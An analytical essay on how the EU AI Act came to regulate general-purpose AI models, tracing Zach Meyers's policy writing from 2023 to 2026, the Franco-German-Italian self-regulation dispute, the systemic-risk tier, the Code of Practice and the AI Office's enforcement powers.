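# Zach Meyers on general-purpose AI and foundation model rules in the EU AI Act

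## How ChatGPT changed the AI Act, and what Meyers argued in September 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national governments sit, each wrote their own version, and negotiators from all three institutions then settled the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for the large, adaptable models behind products like ChatGPT. The final Act includes such rules, which were among the most disputed points of the negotiations.

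Zach Meyers, a competition and regulatory lawyer for more than ten years, has followed that change as a policy analyst. In 2023 he was a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Reform (CER), a pro-European think-tank, and he later became its assistant director. He is now director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), whose members are regulators, universities and companies. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both organisations, though each organisation publishes his work as its authors' own view. Most of his writing on the Act deals with its implementation. There is little record of his views on the negotiations of late 2023, and the main evidence of what he thought as they neared their end is a policy brief from that September, which he wrote with John Springford, then the CER's deputy director.

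### A law built on intended use

The Commission wrote its proposal around the *AI system*, meaning a complete product made up of inputs, a model that processes them, and outputs. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Commission assumed a developer makes such a product for a particular job, such as running industrial machinery or helping a judge. If lawmakers know the job in advance, they know roughly what can go wrong and can sort products by purpose.

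The Commission sorted AI systems into four levels. It wanted to ban a few practices outright, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems, such as those used for biometric identification or as a safety component in another product, would need a *conformity assessment* (a check against the law's requirements) before going on sale, and their makers would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. A third group, including chatbots and image generators, would be subject to disclosure rules so that people would know they were dealing with a machine. All other systems would face no new pre-market rules.

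Most of the duties fell on the *provider*, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market. A firm that uses the system in its work had fewer. The 2021 text called such a firm the "user", but the European Parliament later changed the word to *deployer*, and the final Act kept the new term. This division of duties follows ordinary product-safety thinking. It works well enough for a machine that does one thing, because the designer usually knows most about how the machine can fail.

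### What ChatGPT upset, and what was already in the drafts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The Commission's proposal was by then more than a year and a half old. Meyers and colleagues identify two of its assumptions that ChatGPT cast doubt on.

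The AI Act proposal assumed that each system has a purpose. But people use ChatGPT for drafting letters, fixing code and many things that OpenAI never planned, so there is no single intended use to determine its risk level. The proposal also assumed that the firm selling a system makes the model inside it. ChatGPT is a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT model, which OpenAI can also supply to other firms for products such as Microsoft's Copilot. The proposal gave the firm selling Copilot a clear role, but treated the maker of the model as just another supplier of components.

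Meyers and colleagues point out that lawmakers could have kept the Act's old design without adding a new regime. A model does nothing useful until somebody builds it into a product. The provider of that product could have stayed responsible for it, wherever the model came from, and the Act could have set a product's risk level separately for each of its uses.

On their account, one objection to this was that firms could shift blame endlessly. Firms building systems argued that they could not answer for risks inside somebody else's model, while model makers replied that they could not answer for risks that arise only once another firm uses their model. Lawmakers also worried that a single product would face conflicting rules, and there was a perception that some risks sit in the model itself, however it is used. This last point matters most for AI safety, because it is the only one of these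 reasons that supports regulating a model before anyone has put it to a dangerous use. The three authors report the perception without defending or rejecting it.

They date the new regime to the "legislative process" after ChatGPT, which is correct. They also say that the concept of a general-purpose AI *system* came in at the same time as the rules for models, which is wrong, at least if it means that lawmakers had no such concept before.

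The Council was already working on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT launched. France, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2022, presented a definition of general-purpose AI systems to the member states on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. National envoys unanimously approved a full compromise text on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's launch, and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

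That text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), had a title on systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. If such a system might be put to a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet requirements drawn from those for high-risk systems. These would apply only after the Commission had decided how to adapt them, in a follow-up measure called an implementing act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers would also have to give firms building high-risk products the information those firms needed to comply. A provider would be exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The rules applied even where the provider released only a pre-trained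 model, so the Council was already considering models, though it classed them as systems.

Businesses were unhappy with the draft law well before the trilogues. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, said it was "gravely troubled" that the Act's overall direction would limit the uptake of AI in Europe. Meyers later made a milder version of that argument in September 2023.

Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This version extended the rules further back along the *value chain*, the sequence of firms between a model's development and its use. It defined a *foundation model* as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and it set out the provider's duties in the law itself instead of leaving them to the Commission.

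The list was long. Under the European Parliament text, a provider would have to:

- assess and reduce foreseeable risks through design, testing and analysis;
- check its training data, including for bias;
- reach suitable levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet environmental standards;
- document the model for the firms building on it.

Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that the content was machine-generated. The exemption for open-source components did not cover open-source foundation models. Members of Parliament added that none of this made a foundation model "high-risk" under the Act. They also defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold", without giving a number.

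As Meyers and his co-authors say, rules aimed at models came after ChatGPT. The final Act's term, *general-purpose AI model*, came later still, along with a stricter tier for the most capable models. Both appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November 2023 that tried to merge the two drafts. But member states were discussing systems without a fixed purpose six months before ChatGPT came out, so saying that the launch created the problem would oversimplify. The launch made the question urgent and shifted attention from the product to the model.

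### The September 2023 brief

By September 2023, then, the negotiators had two quite different drafts on the table. Meyers's contribution at that point was mostly about something else. Meyers and Springford (2023), in *How Europe can make the most of AI*, start from Europe's slow growth. European companies take up new technology some 10 to 15 years later than American ones, and in 2021 only 8 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in any form. The authors have the personal computer in mind as a warning. The first one went on sale in 1971, US productivity growth did not visibly benefit until 1995, and Europe never had an equivalent jump because its firms invested less in computing and software. (The 8 per cent figure predates ChatGPT, so it measures the habit of slow adoption and not the response to the new models.)

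Meyers and Springford conclude from this that Europe should worry less about building its own models than about using existing ones. At the time, 73 per cent of large models came from the US and 15 per cent from China, which they consider irrelevant to European productivity. Britain is good at basic research, yet its productivity has been flat for years because its businesses failed to invest in existing technology, while the US of the late 19th century benefited greatly from European inventions. The president of the German AI Association disagreed, warning that industry without home-grown models would "lose parts of the value chain". Meyers and Springford answer that dependence becomes a problem when supply is too concentrated in one country, especially a rival, and that plenty of models were available from several regions, many of them open. But supply was already fairly concentrated, with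 73 per cent of large models coming from the US, so their answer depends on the US being a friendly country.

It also depends on competition between model developers staying healthy, which the authors thought might happen. They cite a Stanford team that built a language model for $600, but that figure excludes what Meta had already paid to train the model the team started from. In the Centre for European Reform's press release, *Europe's biggest AI challenge is low adoption* (2023), Meyers advised regulators to keep "a hands-off approach while competition is thriving" and to move quickly if the market began to close. He was addressing antitrust authorities about market power and was not recommending a hands-off approach to safety.

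The two authors did favour regulation. Existing law already deals with discrimination, defamation and intellectual property, and the EU's Digital Services Act covers some of the risk that online platforms spread disinformation. But the authors thought businesses were unsure how these laws apply to AI. For example, it was unclear whether a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data must retrain it entirely, or whether a developer is liable for what its customers do with the model. Regulators could settle much of this with guidance. But AI could also do harm without breaking any law, and businesses that feared this would be slow to adopt it.

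Large developers had made voluntary commitments to act responsibly, including a set that the White House secured in July 2023. Meyers and Springford thought these useful but tilted in favour of large firms. Nobody can enforce a voluntary promise, so customers have to trust the firm making it, and they will more readily trust a large, well-known firm than an unknown start-up. Binding rules, they argued, would put both on the same footing and make internationally agreed principles enforceable. This reverses the usual complaint that regulation protects incumbents, who can afford the lawyers. They accepted that some small firms would find compliance tough, but expected the gain in trust to outweigh this in the long run. Their argument depends on the relative size of these two effects, for which they offered no evidence. Still, Meyers had opposed relying on promises alone two months before France,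 Germany and Italy came out for self-regulation of foundation models.

They wrote that the Commission's proposal was a "reasonable basis" for increasing trust, provided that lawmakers kept it easy to use AI for low-risk purposes. The later pages of their Centre for European Reform brief are more critical. The Act did nothing to clarify how existing law applies to AI. Its *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test products under supervision without fear of breaking the rules, covered only the Act and data protection law. Its definition of AI was broad enough to include long-established technology such as Google's search algorithms, so "almost all uses of AI" would carry some extra compliance cost.

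That last complaint looks overstated. According to the preamble to the Council of the European Union text, most AI systems faced no specific requirements, and Gstrein and colleagues describe the Act's lowest risk level in the same way. A firm would still have to work out which level it was in, but that is a much smaller burden than the brief implies.

The most substantial criticism in the Centre for European Reform brief is that the Commission would have placed most of the responsibility on the deployer. The 2025 CERRE paper, of which Meyers is also an author, names the system's provider instead, which is the correct reading of the law. The difference is partly one of terminology. The 2023 brief's chart of the value chain uses "deployers" for all the firms between the model developer and the end user, including those that adapt a model, combine several or train one further. Many of those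 firms would count as providers under the Act. The complaint makes sense with that definition, because a European company building on an American model would carry the legal burden while often being unable to see the model's code or training data.

The authors describe the difficulty of deciding who should bear the burden better than they resolve it. Duties on the developer of an open-source model will not stop another firm from altering it and using it unlawfully. Heavy duties on the downstream firm are unfair if it cannot know what is inside the model. The authors concluded that no "one-size-fits-all" approach would work. They expected lawmakers to impose some obligations on most or all model developers, but did not say which obligations they themselves would choose.

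Citing an open letter from more than 150 European chief executives, they warned that a high "baseline" of regulation for every foundation model, even one in low-risk use, could hamper innovation and widen the productivity gap with the US. The warning is much stronger against Parliament's draft, which imposed duties whatever the model's use, than against the Council's, which imposed them only where a high-risk use was possible. It is also in tension with their sympathy for downstream firms. If the firm using a model cannot inspect it, and the developer cannot foresee every use, the developer has to do some of the checking before anybody knows what the use will be. The negotiators had to decide how much checking was proportionate, and the brief gives them no way to measure that.

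Meyers and Springford gave extreme risk two sentences. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had just spoken of a "risk of extinction from AI" in her State of the Union speech. They called this "alarmism", unwarranted for a technology that was useful but "currently no more than an advanced form of autocomplete". They took other dangers more seriously, including job losses and threats to consumer safety, and said their paper covered only economic effects. The remark is an aside with no supporting argument, so it would be a mistake to treat it as Meyers's worked-out position on catastrophic risk.

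The word "currently" also matters, because they were describing the systems of 2023. Their description is now badly out of date. By November 2025 Meyers and colleagues were themselves writing about *agentic AI*, meaning systems that act on their own across changing tasks and settings. This does not make extinction likely, but lawmakers can no longer learn much about what a model can do from the word "autocomplete".

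The brief's advice on timing is less obviously dated, but it matters more. The brief urged Europe to adopt AI quickly and argued that only wider use would reveal whether the technology posed risks that called for more regulation. That makes sense if harms appear early and are small enough to learn from, but people who worry about extinction doubt that they will be. The brief also acknowledged that AI "could quickly introduce new risks", which is in tension with its advice that regulators wait and see.

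## The dispute over self-regulation in late 2023 and the rules that came out of it

Spain chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2023, so its diplomats had to find rules for foundation models that both Parliament and the other member states could accept. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* that they tried a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models, and made some progress at first. According to Bareis (2023) in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, the top tier included *red-teaming* (attacking a model to test whether its safeguards hold) before release and outside audits afterwards.

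Google was already lobbying against parts of this in October, when it published a paper warning against "hasty and substantive changes" to the Act without proper assessment or evidence (Google, 2023). It wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and the Commission to write a separate code of practice with industry and AI experts.

The talks broke down on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models. Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing an alternative.

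### The joint paper and the case for each side

According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. They therefore wanted the Act to deal with general-purpose AI systems and their uses, and to leave the underlying models to a code of conduct based on principles agreed by the G7 countries. Developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of any bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, and any later sanctions would apply only to repeated breaches of the code.

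The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory with nothing to enforce it, and wrote that the plan had no external check and no sanctions. If Agence Europe's account is right, this overstates the problem, because the plan included a European body and eventual sanctions. Still, a developer could have broken the code at least once without being sanctioned.

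Two start-ups that build foundation models, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, had a lot to gain. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), the Fortune journalist David Meyer (not to be confused with Zach Meyers) describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, which had money from SAP and Bosch. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital economy minister until 2022, led its lobbying. These ties don't prove that the companies wrote their governments' policy, and the journalist presents them only as the likely motive. Agence Europe later supported that explanation, reporting that France and Germany were seeking looser rules to protect their national champions.

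Self-regulation could still be the right policy even if it suited a company. A model harms nobody until somebody uses it, and the Act already had rules for dangerous uses. Extra rules for the model would make developers pay for checks on uses that might never happen. In 2023 there was also little agreement on how to test a model for danger, and governments can revise a code of conduct much faster than a law. The costs would burden small European developers most. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* reports that the trade group DigitalEurope and others warned that the Act could regulate start-ups "out of existence".

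Supporters of binding rules replied that a model is often a product in its own right. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points out in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. Bareis adds that a flaw in a foundation model spreads to every product built on it. If the law ignored the model, the cost of finding that flaw would move from a few large developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies.

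Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the Act, rejected the joint paper within days. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other firms, which was what Parliament was asking for anyway. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that leaving foundation models out of the Act would be a "historic failure".

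The supporters of binding rules had the better argument, mainly because a small firm usually can't inspect the model it builds on, so it can't do the developer's checks even if the law requires it to. The worry about start-ups was reasonable, but tiered rules largely address it, because a small developer faces the strict duties only if it builds one of the most powerful models.

### The December deal

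The Commission then offered a compromise text that dropped the words "foundation model". It would have required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands and thought the talks would probably run into 2024. A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

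The last trilogue opened on 6 December and produced a provisional agreement on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of negotiation. The agreement kept binding rules for models. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), much of the substance came from Parliament and the structure from the Council, while other elements came from the EU's recent laws on large online platforms.

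France and Germany kept pressing for looser rules in January. Four member states can be enough to block a law in the Council, and some governments discussed reopening the talks, as Genna (2024) recounts in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Germany's digital minister announced on 30 January that the government would support the deal. National envoys approved it on 2 February, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, and Parliament did so on 13 March.

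### What Meyers said at the time

Meyers discussed the Act publicly during the dispute. On 24 November, six days after the joint paper, the CER released *What does AI mean for Europe?* (Meyers and Zenner, 2023), a podcast in which he talked to Kai Zenner, Voss's head of office and digital policy adviser. According to its short summary, they covered how Europe could benefit from AI while managing its risks, how the Act was progressing and whether it might become a global standard. The summary doesn't mention the joint paper. There appears to be no published transcript, and no press report from those weeks that quotes Meyers on the three governments' proposal, so it is unclear from the written record whether he supported it.

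Meyers comes closest to this subject in *Better regulation in Europe* (Meyers, 2024), which the CER published in March, the month Parliament passed the Act. He wrote that lawmakers had to rework the Act significantly midway through the legislative process, and he took this as a sign that the final law might not be flexible enough to last. He contrasted it with Britain, where the government told AI firms what it expected of them and kept detailed regulation in reserve. He wrote that this lighter approach "seems likely to encourage innovation".

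He was comparing the whole Act with the whole British approach and did not discuss codes of conduct for foundation models, so his remarks can't safely be read as support for the joint paper. Six months earlier, he had also argued that voluntary commitments favour large firms over start-ups.

In the same brief, Meyers complained at length that negotiators in trilogues often change their positions without consulting the people affected or studying the consequences. The resulting law can make sense only as a way to placate all the negotiators. His example was a cybersecurity law, but the AI Act's rules on models also fit the description fairly well. The Commission's impact assessment dates from 2021, before ChatGPT and before anyone had proposed those rules, so it could not have examined them.

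### The rules for all general-purpose AI models

Article 3(63) of the final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. Genna thinks lawmakers chose a definition that might catch too much because a narrow one would have missed important cases, and he expects lawsuits over it.

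The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a company could run a very capable model inside its own laboratory for months, and the model would not count as a general-purpose AI model until release. The rules still cover some of what happens before release, because the provider of a model in the stricter tier must also assess risks that arise from the model's development. But a model that never reaches the market may never come under these rules, however dangerous it is.

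Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the evaluation results. The provider must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Genna regards these as reasonable transparency duties that should not hold back development. They are fairly close to the data sheets in the joint paper, but they are legally binding.

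Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the documentation, though the copyright duties still apply. They lose this exemption if the model presents systemic risk. Parliament's draft had given open-source foundation models no such exemption, so the final text was more favourable to developers on this point. Genna notes that it can be hard to identify the provider of an open-source model, because sometimes a loose community builds it rather than a company.

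### The systemic-risk tier

The stricter tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Genna reasonably calls this close to a tautology, because a model's risk depends on how advanced it is, which is judged by comparison with other advanced models.

Article 51 therefore adds a numerical threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations. A processor that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, while ten thousand of them working together at full speed would need about twelve days. In 2025, Meyers took up the separate question of whether training compute is a good measure of risk.

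A model above the threshold is only presumed to present systemic risk. Under Article 52, its provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it does not, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier, based on factors such as the model's size, the kinds of data it handles and how many people use it. According to Kutterer, the December text presumed that a model had a wide reach once its provider had made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

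The Commission can change the threshold itself through a *delegated act*, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Some such power was unavoidable because any fixed number would soon go out of date. But in March 2024 Meyers criticised the Commission's growing use of delegated acts, which get less scrutiny than ordinary laws. In the year to May 2023, the EU produced 598 delegated and implementing measures, and only three came with an impact assessment. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), he extended this concern to the systemic-risk tier, warning that investors may struggle to plan if the Commission can change which models fall into it.

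Under Article 55, the provider of a model in this tier must do everything that Article 53 requires and also:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Meyers thinks the word "mitigate" is well chosen, because eliminating every risk might be impossible. However, the Act does not set out how much remaining risk is too much for a general-purpose model, so a great deal depends on the regulator's judgement.

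That regulator is the AI Office, inside the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises the models, with advice from a panel of independent scientists. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises the system too. Codes also returned in the final Act as a Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with their legal duties. The code in the joint paper would have replaced those duties.

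### Meyers's later judgement

Meyers's most direct criticism of this outcome came in June 2025, in the Intereconomics article just mentioned. He wrote that the model regime brought "conceptual complexity" and left open who is responsible for what along the value chain. He attributed the regime to lawmakers, who insisted on it in the trilogues under the influence of ChatGPT's "just-announced" release. The timing is off, because ChatGPT was a year old by the December deal. Lawmakers were in a hurry at the end, but Parliament had put duties for foundation models in its draft by June 2023.

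The complaint about responsibility is stronger, because the model regime was meant partly to stop model developers and system providers from shifting blame to each other. In November 2025, Meyers and colleagues described the alternative of keeping the original design and leaving responsibility with the system's provider. They wrote that this could "conceivably" have worked, but did not say that lawmakers should have chosen it.

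The alternative has a problem that the three authors don't discuss. The Act decides which systems are high-risk largely by their intended use, which doesn't cover misuse. No company sells a chatbot for planning cyberattacks, so a law that sorts products by purpose would regulate a general chatbot lightly even if its model were very good at planning such attacks. Lawmakers could have written a special rule for these cases, but it would have had to depend on the model's capabilities, which is close to regulating the models themselves.

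In the same month, Meyers (2025) called the need for such sudden changes "concerning" in *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI*, a paper for IE University. He wanted simpler, principles-based laws that last long enough to give investors confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the CERRE paper, because lawmakers did not need to change the original design suddenly if it could have coped with ChatGPT. If they did need to, the original design was the problem, and adding a model regime was a reasonable repair. The second reading seems closer to what he means, since he criticises laws that have to be changed when a new product appears.

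Lawmakers also had a good reason not to wait. European elections were due in June 2024, followed by a new Parliament and Commission. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A separate law on models, proposed in late 2024 and moving at the same speed, would have arrived in 2028. That is a long time to leave the most capable models without rules of their own, and waiting looks worse now than it did in 2023. Meyers is right that lawmakers wrote the regime quickly and without a proper study of its effects, but he has not shown that a later regime would have been enough of an improvement to justify the wait.

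A middle course was to leave the detailed requirements to the Commission, as the Council had proposed in 2022. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, mentioned a similar option on 15 November, though he said Parliament did not want to delegate. Delegation would have given Meyers the simple, durable law he asks for, but it would also have given the Commission more of the discretion he objects to, because a law that contains only principles leaves someone else to write the details.

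## The Code of Practice and the AI Office, 2024 to 2026

The final Act gives no method for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. European product law usually leaves such detail to *harmonised standards*, technical documents that industry experts write in standard-setting bodies. A company that follows an accepted standard can presume it complies with the law. The Commission had asked for AI standards by April 2025, a deadline Meyers thought unrealistic. The duties for general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025, and lawmakers created the Code of Practice to fill the gap.

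In *Implementing the AI Act*, Meyers (2024) called the Code a world first because it would turn principles for responsible AI into specific practices. It would cover how much providers disclose about their models, how they identify and reduce risks, and how they meet the cybersecurity requirements. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show another way that they meet their duties.

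### The case for co-regulation

The CER published that paper in December 2024, just after von der Leyen had won a second term promising simpler EU rules. Meyers saw the implementation of the AI Act as an early test of her promise. He was fairly positive about the law's substance, mainly because many of its provisions set an outcome without prescribing the steps. Examples include the duty to "mitigate" systemic risks and the rule that a high-risk system's security must be "appropriate". What companies must do to meet the "appropriate" standard can increase as better safeguards become feasible and affordable, without an amendment to the law.

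Somebody still has to decide what such words require in practice. Meyers favours *co-regulation*, in which the law sets the outcome and industry and regulators work out the practical steps together. AI companies know far more than public authorities about how their models work and what can go wrong, so a regulator working alone may struggle to tell whether a company has done enough. In return, the companies know what will count as compliance. Meyers thinks this gives them a reason to bargain in good faith, because the Commission will reject weak standards and the companies will then be left unsure how to comply.

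This last step works only if the Commission can recognise a weak standard, which is difficult because it knows less than the companies. Independent experts can supply some of the missing knowledge, so the argument for co-regulation also supports including people from outside the industry.

Meyers also wanted standard-setting to be open to non-European companies, since most of the largest models come from outside Europe. Donald Trump was about to return to the White House, and Meyers expected disputes with Washington if American firms felt that Europe was treating them unfairly. He also argued that rules would have more influence abroad if global companies willingly helped write them, and noted that 81 per cent of the standards set by CENELEC, a European standards body, match global ones. But that figure isn't clear evidence of European influence, because Europe may simply be adopting what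 others have agreed.

### A thousand participants and nine months

The AI Office first planned to draft the Code privately, mostly with model providers, but dropped the plan after heavy criticism. Meyers thought this decision sensible, but felt the Office then went to the opposite extreme by consulting nearly a thousand participants. The European Commission describes four working groups and three online drafting rounds, each with two weeks for written comments. The AI Office chose independent experts as chairs, who had to finish the Code by the start of May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force.

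Meyers doubted that anyone could weigh so many views properly in that time, especially with academics leading the work "rather than technical experts". He feared that the drafters would include measures that nobody had fully tested, that went beyond the Act, or that lawmakers had failed to agree on. He advised them to turn the Act's outcomes into specific measures, add ways of measuring performance and leave out any "nice to haves". He did credit them with clearly linking each part of the draft then in circulation to a provision of the Act.

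Meyers's contrast between academics and technical experts is weak, because one of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Academics may know little about running a commercial AI lab, but that is a narrower objection. Meyers was more convincing about the timetable. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP, only three weeks before the duties took effect.

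### Who was supposed to write the Code?

Meyers had become more critical by June 2025, before the final version was published. In his Intereconomics article, he called the drafting a "cautionary tale" about abandoning genuine co-regulation. On his reading of Article 56, model providers and national regulators should have done most of the drafting, and the AI Office should only have approved the result. The Commission had instead given civil society and others a significant say. He therefore doubted that the Code would identify the most efficient ways to achieve the law's aims.

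Article 56(3) supports only part of this reading. In the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office "may invite" model providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia, independent experts and others "may support the process". This gives providers and national authorities a more central role than civil society, but it doesn't make them the main drafters, and the AI Office decides whether to invite them. Recital 116 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for "a diverse set of perspectives" and allows the AI Office to consult civil society and experts.

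Meyers could have made a stronger complaint about the chairs, because Article 56(3) gives independent experts a supporting role, yet the AI Office put them in charge of the text. But his reading best fits a process in which providers write most of the draft, which is close to the closed-door plan he had been glad to see dropped six months earlier. He might answer that providers can draft in public, but he didn't explain how that would work, and providers would have an interest in making their own safety tests easy.

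He also reported two competing complaints about the drafts. Industry groups said the drafts made commercially and technically unrealistic demands. Others, including his CERRE colleague Pierre Larouche, thought they were so prescriptive that companies might tick boxes and avoid engaging with what the law was trying to achieve. Both complaints could be true, since a long checklist can be expensive to follow and still fail to achieve the law's aims. The obvious way to discourage box-ticking is to write broader requirements, but these would give companies less of the certainty that Meyers values in co-regulation, and he doesn't say how much of it he would give up.

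According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Lawyers for EU Commission, Parliament clash on AI Act interpretations*, officials in the European Parliament argued that the Code underestimated concerns about fundamental rights and democracy, and disagreed with the Commission's lawyers about what the Act required. If they were right, the drafters had given too little weight to duties in the Act, the reverse of what Meyers feared.

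### Certainty for investors and an assertive AI Office

In both papers, Meyers worried that the Commission's power over the systemic-risk tier would deter investors. AI companies need a lot of computing power, and he noted in 2025 that virtually none were profitable. Investors therefore have to rely on long-term expectations, which costly new duties could upset. He wanted the Commission to issue early guidelines on whether and how it planned to extend the law's scope, and to be cautious about extending it.

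Publishing guidelines would take little effort and seems clearly worthwhile. The advice to be cautious is harder to accept for the most capable models, because the Commission has this power so that it can respond when a new kind of model turns out to be dangerous. Meyers also gives no example of an investor who held back because the tier might change. He says that some tech firms slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act, but he doesn't link those delays to this power.

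Meyers sometimes favoured more legislation, and he regretted the Commission's decision to drop a proposed directive on AI liability. The directive might have made the rules more complex, but it could also have settled some of the questions about responsibility that he thought the rules for general-purpose models left open.

Meyers also worries about the number of supervisors, which he called a "bewildering combination of authorities" in 2024. They include the AI Office and its scientific panel, an AI Board, an advisory forum and, in each member state, separate bodies to oversee conformity assessments and to police systems already on sale. One country might choose its data protection agency and another a product-safety regulator, and the two could interpret the same rules differently. Meyers thinks this is what went wrong with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. By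 2025 he was suggesting that the AI Office might need "a much more assertive role", issuing guidelines and settling differences before they spread.

Meyers was writing about consistency between national authorities, not calling for tougher policing of AI labs. Fragmentation is a much smaller problem for general-purpose AI models, which have a single supervisor.

His description of the Act as a whole also changed between the two papers. In 2024 he wrote that it reflected the EU's "precautionary approach to risk" and consciously made it harder for firms to experiment. In 2025 he wrote that the law was not "excessively precautionary", and contrasted it with the "techno-libertarian" approach of the United States. This looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind, because both papers praise the same flexible provisions and the second still refers to the law's precautionary approach,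 which it says critics want to reconsider.

### What the final Code contains and who signed it

The final Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few that make the most advanced models. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework setting out how it will assess systemic risks and what level of risk it will accept. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

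Companies therefore propose their own limits and have to justify them to the regulator, which is much closer to co-regulation than the "cautionary tale" suggests. The dialogue continues after signing in a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, problems Meyers had warned about in December 2024. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it misses out on the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission promised them. The signatures are harder to interpret because a company might sign a code it dislikes to get these benefits. But so many leading developers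 are unlikely to have signed if they thought the demands were impossible to meet.

### The AI Office gets its powers

In the first year of the rules on models, the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute helped shape those rules. He argued that lawmakers had successfully adapted the Act to ChatGPT, but that nobody would know whether they had done enough until the Commission had to use its powers.

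Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can also fine a company simply for refusing an information request. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

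Sources disagree about whether the AI Office can restrict a model from the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that it cannot. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reports that it can, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* lists market restriction and recall among the measures the Commission can request. The word "request" may explain the difference. Scannell seems to be wrong that the power doesn't exist, but he may be right that the Commission's strongest sanction is a fine.

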